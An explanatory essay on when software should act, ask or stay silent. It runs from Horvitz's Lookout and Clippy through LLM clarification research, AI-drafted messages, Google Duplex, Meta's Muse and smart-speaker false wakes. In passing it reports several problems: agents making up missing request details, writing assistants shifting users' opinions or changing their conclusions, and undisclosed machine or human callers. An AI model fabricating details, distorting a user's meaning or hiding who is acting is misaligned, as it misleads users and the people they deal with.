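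In one of Lookout's modes, an animated character asked the question aloud, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away". If the user was too busy to answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler. He did not report a comparison of people working with and without Lookout, so the paper supports the reasoning behind the software better than it supports the software's usefulness.

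### The threshold for acting

Horvitz based the decision on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. There are four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. Two differences between them matter. Let B be the benefit of acting rather than doing nothing when she wants the action, and L the loss from acting when she does not. If p is the probability that she wants it, the expected gain from acting is

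p × B − (1 − p) × L

Acting and doing nothing are equally good when this is zero, which means that p × B = L − p × L. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p* = L / (L + B)

The software should act above p* and leave her alone below it. Horvitz graphed this result as two straight lines that cross at p*.

In an invented example, an unwanted calendar window causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and a wanted one saves her 0.8 units of effort. The threshold is 1 / 1.8, or 0.56. If the probability that she wants the window is 0.7, Lookout should open the calendar, for an expected gain of 0.26. If she is about to give a presentation and an unwanted window would cause 4 units of annoyance, the threshold rises to 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. Lookout should then leave the screen unchanged for the same message.

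The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, which varies with circumstances. Horvitz noted that L rises when the user is concentrating on something else and falls when she has a large screen with room for another window. When she is in a hurry, B rises because she loses more by doing the job herself, so the threshold falls. If she is both hurried and concentrating, these effects oppose each other, and software that detects only that she is "busy" cannot determine which is larger.

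### What a question costs

Software can also ask the user whether she wants an action. Asking does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is worse than doing what she wants without asking, because she has to stop and answer. Horvitz let the penalty for asking depend on whether she wanted the action. The arithmetic is simpler if the penalty is always c and she always answers correctly.

Asking then has an expected gain of p × B − c, so it beats silence when p is above c / B. Acting without asking saves c but brings the loss L with probability 1 − p, so it beats asking when p is above 1 − c / L. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the software asks when p is between them. The numbers below are again invented, with B fixed at 0.8.

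| Loss from an unwanted action (L) | Cost of a question (c) | Stay silent below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

As the cost of asking rises, the range in which the software should ask shrinks from both ends. Across the first three rows, the software begins to ignore some messages it used to ask about and to act on others without permission. At a cost of about 0.44, the two thresholds meet at 0.56, the original p*, and the software no longer has any reason to ask. A designer who tries to spare users from questions may therefore make the software act without permission more often.

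That assumes that only questions interrupt people, but unwanted windows do too, so deep concentration should raise L as well as c. If L doubles from 1 to 2 and c from 0.1 to 0.2, the lower threshold rises from 0.125 to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 0.90. The software then waits in some cases where it would have asked, but it doesn't act unasked any more often.

The software can also wait for a better moment. Horvitz's group measured how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. People took longer with longer messages, until the delay levelled off, and Lookout used this pattern to time its offers. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), by Horvitz and co-authors, applied the same reasoning to email notifications, weighing the disruption of interrupting someone now against the harm of delaying the message. A notice that a meeting has moved to this afternoon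 loses most of its value by the evening, whereas a newsletter can wait until the recipient takes a break.

### The paperclip

By then Microsoft had shipped a much more famous program that offered unrequested help, the Office Assistant in Office 97. Most people knew this animated character as a paperclip called Clippy. Part of it came from Lumière, a project that Horvitz and his colleagues had started in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) described a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet.

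The researchers first tested whether human experts could work out what users were trying to do. People worked through spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could infer the users' goals, but they found it hard and were seldom sure. When the advice was bad, users still took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts mistook this for a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and wrote things like "if you are trying to do x, then...".

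The prototype covered about 40 problems. It looked for clues such as a search through several menus, an undone command or a sudden pause, and used them to estimate what kind of help the user needed and, separately, how likely she was to welcome any help at that moment. A small window appeared only if that likelihood passed a threshold she had set with a slider, which Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, calls a "volume control". If she ignored the window, it disappeared with a brief apology, and the prototype offered no more help until its estimate of her needs had changed.

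The Office Assistant kept some of the inference but dropped this way of deciding when to appear. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it covered up to thousands of goals in each program, but it considered only a few recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. Users saw the results of the probabilistic reasoning only if they asked for help, while a simpler set of rules triggered the unrequested tips. Horvitz recalled that his team worried when they heard of this plan because they expected the tips to distract people.

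Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives a different account in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. He agrees that deciding when the Assistant should appear was the hardest part, but says the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands. He was hurt when a researcher told the press that the product had used too little of the researchers' technology, since he regarded the Assistant as their work too. The Assistant's failure cannot settle this dispute, because Microsoft never released the prototype's rule for interrupting users.

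Sinofsky considers the real mistake to be how the Assistant responded to letters. When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant remarked that she seemed to be writing a letter. That guess was probably right most of the time, but the p in Horvitz's rule is the probability that she wants help, which was surely much lower for anyone who had written a letter before. A fixed trigger on the word "Dear" could not estimate that probability separately from the probability that she was writing a letter, as Lumière did.

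The benefit was also small. A user who accepted the offer got what Sinofsky calls an "incredibly complicated" series of options, most of which went unused. If a question burdens the user at least as much as the help would benefit them, c / B is 1 or more, and no probability is high enough to justify asking.

People disliked more than the timing. For *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen agents. He found that people's responses depended on what the software called the agent, whether it looked like a character, and whether it observed social etiquette or told jokes. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes him calling Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do". A designer could consider all of this when deciding whether the software should interrupt, but would have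 to discover it first. Microsoft's extensive testing did not give enough warning. *Hardcore Software* describes frequent praise in test sessions, along with open hostility from technical users. One session may also be a poor guide to how people feel after a hundred interruptions.

In 2001 Microsoft announced that Office XP would turn the Assistant off by default, saying the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary.

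### When a language model should ask

Lookout had to estimate whether its user wanted one particular service. Someone who types a request to a language-model assistant wants something, but the request may have several meanings. Suppose a user asks for "the usual room" on Friday, and her past bookings suggest a 60% chance that she means the large room and a 40% chance that she means the small one. If a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, booking the large room without asking has an expected value of 0.6. Asking first raises that to 1, minus the inconvenience of the question on the same scale. The gain of 0.4 is called the value of information, and the assistant should ask if the inconvenience is smaller than that.

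*Value of Information* (2026) gave language models a method for making this calculation before each question. The paper compared the method with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions, under several penalties for communicating with the user. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points of utility where the penalty was high. Designers also don't have to retune it when the value of the user's time changes, as they would with a fixed number of questions.

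A method called REVOIR, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), also considers that the user may correct the assistant after it acts. It simulates how much better the assistant could do after hearing an answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. On a test called ADAPT, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences without extra training. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. In principle, extra answers should never make a good decision-maker worse, so that assistant probably asked poor questions or used the answers badly.

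Other researchers choose questions by how much the answers would reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer shifts the model's estimate towards the user's true goal. This is easier to calculate than the question's benefit, but a question can reduce uncertainty without being useful. If only the large room is free on Friday, asking which room she prefers removes all the uncertainty about her preference but doesn't affect the booking. The paper tries to avoid this by requiring that a question also improve the agent's later use of its software. REVOIR, which calculates the benefit directly, did better than a method based on information gain alone and asked fewer questions.

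Without such methods, language models tend to ask too little. According to the information-gain paper, one reason is that developers train them mainly to answer questions rather than to notice when they need to ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews two earlier tests that showed this tendency. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents given requests with missing or ambiguous details tended to make up the missing values. AgentAbstain's own test pairs each task in which an agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act, so an agent cannot do well by asking every time.

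This is roughly the reverse of Clippy's fault, which was offering help to people who had not asked for it. These models fail to question people who have just asked for something and may be glad to explain it. A short question is much less disruptive at that point than an hour later, when the user is busy with something else.

The burden of asking also depends on how many agents need an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment in which four purchasing tasks compete for one person's attention. In each task, an agent has to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver by a deadline it hasn't been given. It can ask the person or search a packet of documents, most or all of them misleading. It can also do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, such as finding each supplier's current quote and calculating the full cost of delivery. The experiment varies the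 cost of a search and how available the person is, and compares four policies, including one that always asks and one that searches once before asking. Waiting is more useful here than it was for Lookout, because the agent can make progress while it waits.

An agent that needs to ask should not wait too long. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing a decision to someone else helps most before the agent has committed to an action, and may help less as the effects of its actions accumulate. An agent that is unsure about the date of a meeting should ask before it sends twelve invitations, because an answer that comes afterwards is too late to prevent a mistake.

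### Where the numbers come from

All these rules depend on a reliable p, and a probability can be wrong even when the program that produced it separates the two classes well. Half of Lookout's original training messages were relevant to a calendar. Suppose only one message in ten is relevant in a real inbox. Unless the designer corrects for the difference, a message that Lookout gives a probability of 0.9 has a true probability of 0.5, and Lookout would open the calendar when it should ask.

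It is even harder to determine how good or bad each outcome would be for the user, because only the user can judge that. Lookout let people enter these values as utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a judgement about the outcomes. A threshold of 0.9 for choosing between acting and doing nothing implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good, and few users would know whether they meant that. Software could instead learn the values from users' behaviour, but the Lumière experiments showed that people may follow bad advice and appear to welcome it.

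Rare but very harmful errors cause the most trouble. Suppose an agent's action benefits its user by 1 unit when she wants it but harms her by 1,000 when she doesn't, as a payment to the wrong company might. Acting is then better than doing nothing only if the probability that she wants the action is above about 0.999. To be 95% confident that no more than one action in 1,000 is unwanted, a developer would need to see about 3,000 similar cases without an error. Few users will ever make 3,000 similar payments, and other people's cases may not resemble hers.

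The developer may also have misjudged the loss from a mistake. If a mistaken payment actually loses 10,000 units, an agent that acts at a probability of 0.999 loses about 10 units on average for each unit it gains. Its record will look excellent until the first mistake, which comes on average after about a thousand payments.

If a wrong action carries a loss of 1,000 and a question carries a loss of 0.1, the upper threshold is 0.9999, so the agent should ask nearly every time. Approval prompts in coding agents follow this reasoning, but it holds only if the user considers each question before answering. A user who has approved the last 500 payments may well approve a wrong one without considering it.

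## Communication software that writes and speaks for its user

An ordinary email program does not need to estimate what its user wants, because she writes the message herself, checks it and sends it, and the recipient sees the same words. On the telephone she has nothing to read, but she hears herself speak and can correct a mistake as soon as the other person sounds confused. Software increasingly does this work for her. It filters messages, suggests replies, writes whole drafts, sends them and makes telephone calls, and each of these takes away something she used to do or know.

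### A channel or a participant

Email grew out of shared computers. Gunkel (2009), in *Beyond mediation*, describes how users of an MIT mainframe set up a program called MAILBOX in the early 1960s to leave one another messages. In 1971 the engineer Ray Tomlinson sent a message from one machine to another, and by 1974 email made up an estimated 75% of the traffic on ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Researchers called such systems "computer-mediated communication" and mostly treated the computer as a channel, like a telephone wire.

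In a 1985 essay that Gunkel discusses, Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert distinguished between communicating *through* a computer, which stands between sender and receiver, and communicating *with* a computer, which answers the user. Gunkel argues that his field studied the first almost exclusively and so missed what was new. A bad telephone line changes a message by accident, whereas people use computers partly because computers sort, reformat and select messages.

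One of Gunkel's examples is the spam filter. It doesn't change the words of a message, but it means the sender can't be sure the recipient will see them. When a filter blocks a message, often neither person finds out. Gunkel concludes that the computer marks the end of media as people have known them. That goes too far for ordinary email, most of which still arrives as written, and he accepts that the older view of the computer as a channel holds as a special case. But he is right that "channel" no longer describes everything an email program does.

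*Environments for cooperating agents*, by Dix, Finlay and Hassell, divides an interface into passive objects, active agents (some human, some automatic) and the medium, the environment where the agents act on the objects and communicate with one another. In an email program, the messages are objects, the mailbox is the medium, and the sender, recipient, spam filter and drafting software are all agents. This description suits current software better than a choice between "through" and "with", because one program may carry one message, hide another and write a third within the same minute. However, it does not show how much of the work each agent does.

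In 2020, Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" (quoted in *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, 2025). A spam filter falls outside this definition because it doesn't change the text. Two of their dimensions are magnitude, which is how much the software changes a message, and autonomy, which is how far it can do so without the sender's supervision.

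Autonomy and magnitude can vary separately. An out-of-office reply has high autonomy because it is sent automatically while its author is away, but it has no magnitude because she wrote every word beforehand. A program that writes a long letter and waits for its user's approval has high magnitude and low autonomy. *Intersubjective Model* observed in 2025 that systems that could make large changes rarely had high autonomy, and that users usually kept control of significant alterations.

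### Suggested replies

A suggested reply is a short answer, such as "Sounds good!", that the user can send with one tap. The software writes the words, but the user still chooses which answer to send and when. Suggested replies spread quickly, and in 2017 they made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail, according to a figure cited in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023).

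Hohenstein and her co-authors studied how suggested replies affect the two people in a conversation. They recruited 219 pairs of online workers, who discussed a policy issue for about seven minutes in a messaging program built for the study. They randomly assigned each person, independently of the partner, to see Google's suggested replies or not. Participants could not see whether their partner had them. Afterwards, they rated how cooperative, friendly and dominant their partner had been, and guessed how often the partner had used suggestions.

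People with access to suggested replies used them for an average of 14.3% of their messages, and access raised the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2%. The more participants believed their partner was using suggested replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, and the less close they felt to that person. Actual use of more suggested replies, however, made partners seem more cooperative and made participants feel closer to them.

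The result about real use is better supported than the result about belief. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would prove little about the effect of real use, because friendly people might tap friendly suggestions more often. The researchers therefore relied on the random draw, which made some partners use more suggestions for reasons unrelated to their character. Belief was not randomized, so someone who found her partner cold may have decided afterwards that he had used suggestions. Belief also correlated only weakly with real use, at 0.22, so one accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A person who writes every word herself can therefore still face the social penalty if her partner believes she used suggestions.

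In a second experiment, each of 291 pairs got Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones, or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or the positive ones did. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, so it came mostly from the messages people had tapped rather than from seeing the suggestions. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none.

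The participants were all strangers with nothing at stake, and suspecting that a reply is automatic may do more harm between friends. The review *Human 2.0* found that people often see messages as less sincere when they believe AI helped write them, particularly in emotionally important situations. People seem to object more to the idea that the sender saved herself effort than to the AI itself.

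### Drafts and the people who send them

When software drafts a whole message, the sender gives up composing as well as wording. She types an instruction and checks the result. Lookout, Horvitz's program of the 1990s, filled in calendar appointments in much the same way, but users could check an appointment's date and subject at a glance. A letter is harder to check because the sender must also consider its tone, the order of its points and what it leaves out.

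People vary a great deal in whether they check what the software writes for them. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) examined how students write to their instructors. Students used to work out what to say before and during the writing, but those who asked an AI system for the message did this while writing the instruction, if at all. Some participants sent the generated text unchanged, and others only replaced the placeholders with real names and details. The paper draws the editing step with a dotted line because it is optional.

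*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials with real patients, clinicians rarely used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

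The contrast probably reflects differences in knowledge as well as in stakes. The people who most want a draft may be the least able to check it. A nurse who has answered many questions about medication can quickly spot a wrong sentence, but a student who asks for help because he does not know how to address a professor cannot easily tell whether the draft has got it right.

Checking is also harder when the sender has trouble saying what is wrong. *PersonaMail* (2026) reports that users struggled to describe the tone they wanted, and that most programs let them either regenerate the whole message or change individual words. One participant, who was asking a supervisor to pay for equipment, wanted an informal opening, a more formal justification and a simple account of his motives. He wanted to handle each part separately.

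Another approach has the user make decisions before the software drafts a reply. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), the software reads an incoming email, asks the user questions about it and writes the reply from her answers. If a colleague proposes a meeting, for instance, she first decides whether to attend. The researchers compared this with writing instructions for a chatbot, in an experiment with 12 people and a field study with eight. Replying became more efficient and took less work, and quality did not fall. Twenty people are too few to settle much, but the design has a clear advantage for oversight because the user makes each decision herself instead of finding it already made in a draft.

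### When the draft changes the writer's mind

Reading a message before sending it works as a check only if the user knows what she meant to say. Software can change the meaning of a text while appearing only to improve it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared the revisions people made by hand to their first drafts of essays on self-driving cars with the edits three commercial language models made to the same drafts. The models' edits often changed the writer's conclusion, removing particular claims and making the essay more neutral or more favourable to the cars. The models were small ones from 2025 and the texts were essays rather than emails, but a complaint to a landlord could lose its point in the same way.

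A careful writer might notice that and restore her claim, but she would find it harder to notice a change in her own opinion. An early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), found that people who wrote about social media with a biased assistant shifted their opinions. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising.

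Two larger experiments followed, with 2,582 participants. People wrote about important social issues while an assistant offered biased completions of their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Scientific American reports that participants mostly didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said they had warned people before and after the task, and that "nothing helped".

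*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, suggests how this happens. People normally start by searching their memory for something to say, but when suggestions appeared at the cursor, they started by evaluating and elaborating on those. Each suggestion may look acceptable by itself, so a writer can approve every sentence and still end up with an argument she would not have started.

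The results weaken the assumption that a person who has read and approved a message must have meant it. A tired user who reads "I'd be glad to take this on by Friday" in a draft may come to believe that she would be glad to. But the results do not show that an ordinary drafting program changes anyone's politics, because the researchers made these assistants biased on purpose and most work email is not about contested social questions.

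### Sending without reading

When software also sends the messages it writes, nobody on the sender's side has to read them first. Meta advertises its assistant Muse partly by saying that it can send emails on its own. Such a program is high in both magnitude and autonomy, a combination that *Intersubjective Model* still described as rare in 2025.

When software sends messages for its user, she can check them in her sent folder only after they have gone out. If the software has accepted an invitation for the wrong evening, she can write again and apologise. But if it has told a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer may act on that promise before she sees the message, and a court may have to decide whether she is bound by it.

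A short delay before sending would let the user stop a message, and she could also set limits in advance, as sellers on Kasbah did when they set their lowest price. For example, she might let the software confirm appointments with people already in her address book but require her approval for anything that mentions money. Rules like these would not keep the software from sounding curt to a colleague who has just lost a parent.

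### Google Duplex

When software makes a telephone call, its user cannot review a draft, because the other person hears each sentence as the software speaks it, and what it should say next depends on the answer. In May 2018, Google announced Duplex, a system that makes such calls. A user asked for a restaurant reservation or a haircut appointment, and Duplex telephoned the business while the user did something else.

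*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explains how the system worked. A speech recogniser turned the other person's words into text. A neural network trained on recordings of telephone conversations used that text, the history of the call and the details of the request to produce an answer, which a synthetic voice spoke. The engineers added hesitations such as "um", partly to cover the time the system needed to respond. After a "hello?" it could respond within a tenth of a second by using a faster but less reliable method. The engineers limited Duplex to a few narrow tasks because it could not hold a general conversation.

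Google also had human operators support Duplex. When the system detected that it could not finish a task, such as scheduling an unusually complicated appointment, it signalled to an operator, who could complete it. For each new type of task, experienced operators listened to the calls and intervened as needed until the system was good enough to work alone. Google's staff supervised these calls as they happened, and the user was not on the line.

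The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes how the newspaper's reporters booked four tables with Duplex. One call, to a Thai restaurant in California, came from a man with an Irish accent who Google later confirmed was in a call centre. The waiter called his voice "perfectly human", and when someone asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said he was not.

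People had made three of the four bookings. During the fourth, which was automated, the restaurant's manager unexpectedly asked whether there would be children in the party. The machine replied that it was booking for a client and was not sure. The answer was sensible and impressed the manager, but the user would have known whether children were coming and could have told the manager if she had made the call herself.

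Google told the newspaper that about 25% of Duplex calls began with a person, and that a person stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so people were involved in roughly 36% of calls. By those figures, the newspaper exaggerated when it called Duplex "still largely operated by humans", and four bookings, two of them at the same restaurant, are too few to show otherwise. Google's reasons for using people had little to do with the quality of the machine's speech. For example, it might be unsure whether a restaurant took reservations, or suspect that the user was a spammer.

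### Meta's human callers

Muse, which Meta released in September 2026, makes more varied calls. Users can have it book a haircut, ask whether a shop has something in stock or collect quotes from contractors. CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse* notes that the user gets a summary and a transcript after the call. The calls sometimes go well. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a Meta researcher who wrote that Muse had worked through a company's telephone menu, waited on hold and resolved his problem with customer service.

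Other calls failed because of the person at the other end. Reuters saw internal Meta posts in which an employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, Meta responded by letting Muse pass a request to a human contractor in a call centre, who would make and complete the call. Meta turned this on for half of its employees in mid-September, and those who objected could join an opt-out group.

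A vice-president at Meta wrote that some tests suggested a success rate of 95 to 98% when people made the calls. She said the software's rate was lower but gave no figure, so outsiders can't calculate how much the contractors added. It is easy to believe that they helped, since a receptionist who hangs up on a machine will usually talk to a person.

The employees objected mainly on privacy grounds. One wrote that a tester "was not made aware of the caller being human and was only told after", and that the tester was worried about what he had shared when he thought only software would handle it. Someone who asks Muse to book a doctor's appointment might well give a machine details she would keep from a stranger. Meta told its staff that the contractors had a lot of training in keeping data safe. An employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another employee had asked Muse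 to negotiate his cable bill and learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

The vice-president conceded that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosure, and Meta withdrew the feature for the time being. A spokesperson called the employees' response "overwhelmingly positive" and promised disclosures before any public release. The reports establish that Meta tested human callers on its own staff, but not that contractors made calls for the public.

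Meta had done something similar a decade earlier with an assistant called M. People carried out about 70% of its tasks, according to later media estimates. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a shopping service in 2024 that used human checkers to prevent wrong purchases, according to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. The company did not disclose how often the checkers intervened. OpenAI's Operator, by contrast, returned control to the user when it got stuck.

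A user can oversee the software better if it returns tasks it cannot complete, because she then knows that it has failed and what remains to be done. If a hidden contractor completes them instead, she is spared the work, and he may do it better than the software would, but she misjudges how capable her assistant is and who has her information. She might conclude from ten successful calls that the software is reliable when the contractor made them.

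### Telling people that a machine is speaking

When Google first demonstrated Duplex, the receptionist on the recording did not know that she was talking to software. Scientific American reported that critics objected to this more than to anything else. A year later, in the automated call that The New York Times witnessed, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service.

This kind of honesty has disadvantages for the user, as the insurance company's behaviour shows. In the chat experiment, participants also thought less of partners whom they suspected of using suggested replies. Users and companies therefore have a reason not to disclose that they use the software, and it would be optimistic to rely on them to do so voluntarily.

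Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The duty covers both chatbots and telephone agents. It probably does not cover an email that software drafts and a person sends under her own name, because the recipient is dealing with her.

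In February 2024 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller who uses one must state at the start who is responsible for the call and, for most calls to mobile phones, must have the recipient's prior consent. The caller can meet both conditions without saying that the voice is synthetic.

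California goes further for text. Since 2019 it has banned using bots to mislead people online about whether the bot is artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026 it has also required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human.

All these rules protect people who might mistake a machine for a human. Meta's tester mistook a human for a machine, so a duty to announce a machine would not have helped him. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more relevant, because it requires companies to tell people who will receive their personal data, at least by category, and those recipients include call-centre contractors. But a line in a privacy policy would hardly have prevented his surprise. Before typing his request, he needed to know that a person might handle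 it, so that he could leave something out or make the call himself. One of Meta's employees asked for a setting that would let users decide whether people may handle their calls.

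## Voice assistants that listen without being attended to

Someone who has Muse telephone a shop has chosen to give it a task, but a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, also processes the speech of people who have not asked it to do anything. It must analyse every sound in the room to detect its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". It does this listening unattended, although most of the commands people then give it are about as direct as pressing a button.

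### From sound to action

Apple says its devices detect "Siri" and "Hey Siri" through a series of increasingly thorough checks. On a phone, a low-power processor runs all the time and keeps only a short stretch of recent sound. A small neural network compares each moment of that sound with the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, with silence and with other noise. The phone then combines the results into one score and discards anything that scores too low.

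If the score is high enough, the main processor runs a larger network on the same audio. The phone then compares the voice with the owner's, using five phrases she spoke when she set it up. Finally, it checks whether the whole request seems meant for Siri. "Siri, what time is it?" usually has one plausible transcription, while background noise or unrelated conversation often has several. Another check is for sentences in which people talk about Siri instead of to it.

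Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, traced how an Amazon Echo handles a request by taking control of one and decrypting its traffic. When the speaker detected its wake word, it turned on a light and began sending sound to Amazon. Amazon's servers checked for the wake word again, turned the speech into text, worked out what the user wanted and sent back a spoken answer. For a request to turn off the lights, the last step would have been a command to a lamp.

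The small first detector saves power. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017) describes Google's design, in which the second stage briefly draws 10 to 100 times as much current as the first. The engineers could usually adjust the first stage so that it triggered the second only a few times an hour, even when people talked constantly.

### Listening and commands

A voice assistant's listening and the actions that follow it differ in who starts them, who chooses the steps, whether a person must pay attention, and whether she can stop them.

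| | Who starts? | Who chooses? | Must she attend? | Can she stop it before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for the wake word | Speaker | Speaker | No | Only by muting it beforehand |
| Setting a timer | User | User | While she speaks | Yes, until it rings |
| A nightly routine | A schedule she set | User, in advance | No | Yes, if she remembers it |
| Ordering a meal | User | User and assistant | Until she confirms | Yes, if it asks first |
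| An unrequested reminder | Assistant | Assistant | No | No, but it is only a message |

A cook who says "set a timer for ten minutes" is using the voice assistant as a tool, because she starts the action and decides what it will be. The timer then runs without her, as a clockwork timer would. Her hands are busy, which is the one case where Shneiderman and Maes both expected speech to be useful.

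People seem to use voice assistants mostly by telling them exactly what to do. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese news report on the launch of a new version of Alexa, gives Amazon's figures for Japan. In one year, Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions there, and customers played over 520 million hours of music through Echo speakers. An Amazon manager gave examples of commands, such as "turn on the air conditioner". Amazon chose these figures for a product launch, and they do not show what share of all requests such commands make up.

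### False wakes and missed commands

A voice assistant can wake when nobody has said the wake word, or fail to wake when somebody has. Lowering the detection score required to wake it reduces missed commands but increases false wakes. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, scores ran from 0 to 1 and the speaker woke above 0.57. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call, presumably because other sound makes the wake word harder to detect.

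Even a very accurate detector makes regular mistakes because it makes so many decisions. Suppose it decides once a second and wakes wrongly once in every 100,000 decisions. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it wakes by mistake about 0.9 times a day. If its owner gives 20 commands a day and it misses 5% of them, she has to repeat herself once a day, and about 4% of the speaker's wakes are false. If she gives only two commands a day, the same 0.9 false wakes make up nearly a third of the total.

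A stricter threshold that allowed one error per million decisions would cut false wakes to one every 12 days, but the speaker would miss more commands. Owners notice every missed command but may never notice a false wake, so a manufacturer that tunes its speakers according to customers' complaints has a reason to make them too sensitive.

A second stage makes the choice less severe. If the first stage wrongly passes one decision in 10,000 and the second rejects nine out of ten of those, the result is again one false wake per 100,000 decisions, but the first stage can be set to accept real commands much more readily. *Robust Wake-Up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles* (2023) describes a system in which designers can set a separate threshold for each stage. A real command has to pass both, so misses could add up. The Google engineers avoided most of this by training both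 stages on the same data, so the stages tend to miss the same commands.

Detection also improves when the system waits for more audio in doubtful cases. In *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020), Apple researchers did this while accepting clear cases at once. With the system set to allow one false alarm per 100 hours, this cut missed wake phrases by 66% and lengthened the average delay by only 17%. Because people repeat themselves after a failed first try, Apple's phones also accept a looser match for a short time afterward, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says 'Hey Siri' Detection Briefly Becomes Extra Sensitive* (2017).

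### Playing television to smart speakers

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London measured false wakes by playing television dialogue to seven smart speakers. They played 134 hours from 12 series, including *The West Wing* and *Narcos*, twice in each country. A camera recorded when a speaker lit up, and the researchers used the subtitles to exclude cases where an actor had said the wake word.

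An older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had the highest rate, 0.95 false wakes an hour, during the series *Riverdale*. Across all 12 series, the project page by Dubois and colleagues gives at most 0.40 an hour for any speaker. That figure is probably too high, because it divides 54 different false wakes by 134 hours, but the researchers collected them over two playings, or 268 hours. The real rate was between 0.20, if each false wake happened only once, and 0.40, if every one happened both times. Three hours of such dialogue a day would then produce between 0.6 and 1.2 false wakes on the worst speakers, close to the 0.9 in the invented example. In early 2020, the press reported up to 19 recordings a day, based on preliminary findings that the researchers have since replaced.

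Schönherr and colleagues played 13 samples of television, news and other recorded speech, each a day long, to 11 speakers. Alexa woke by mistake 99 times, Microsoft's Cortana 197 times and Apple's HomePod only 8 times, although Dubois and colleagues had counted 51 false wakes on a HomePod in less than half as much material. Unlike Dubois and colleagues, Schönherr and colleagues counted a false wake only if it happened again in at least one of ten replays, and the HomePod's tended not to recur reliably. The speakers also ran different software in the two studies, so a buyer could not safely rank products by either one.

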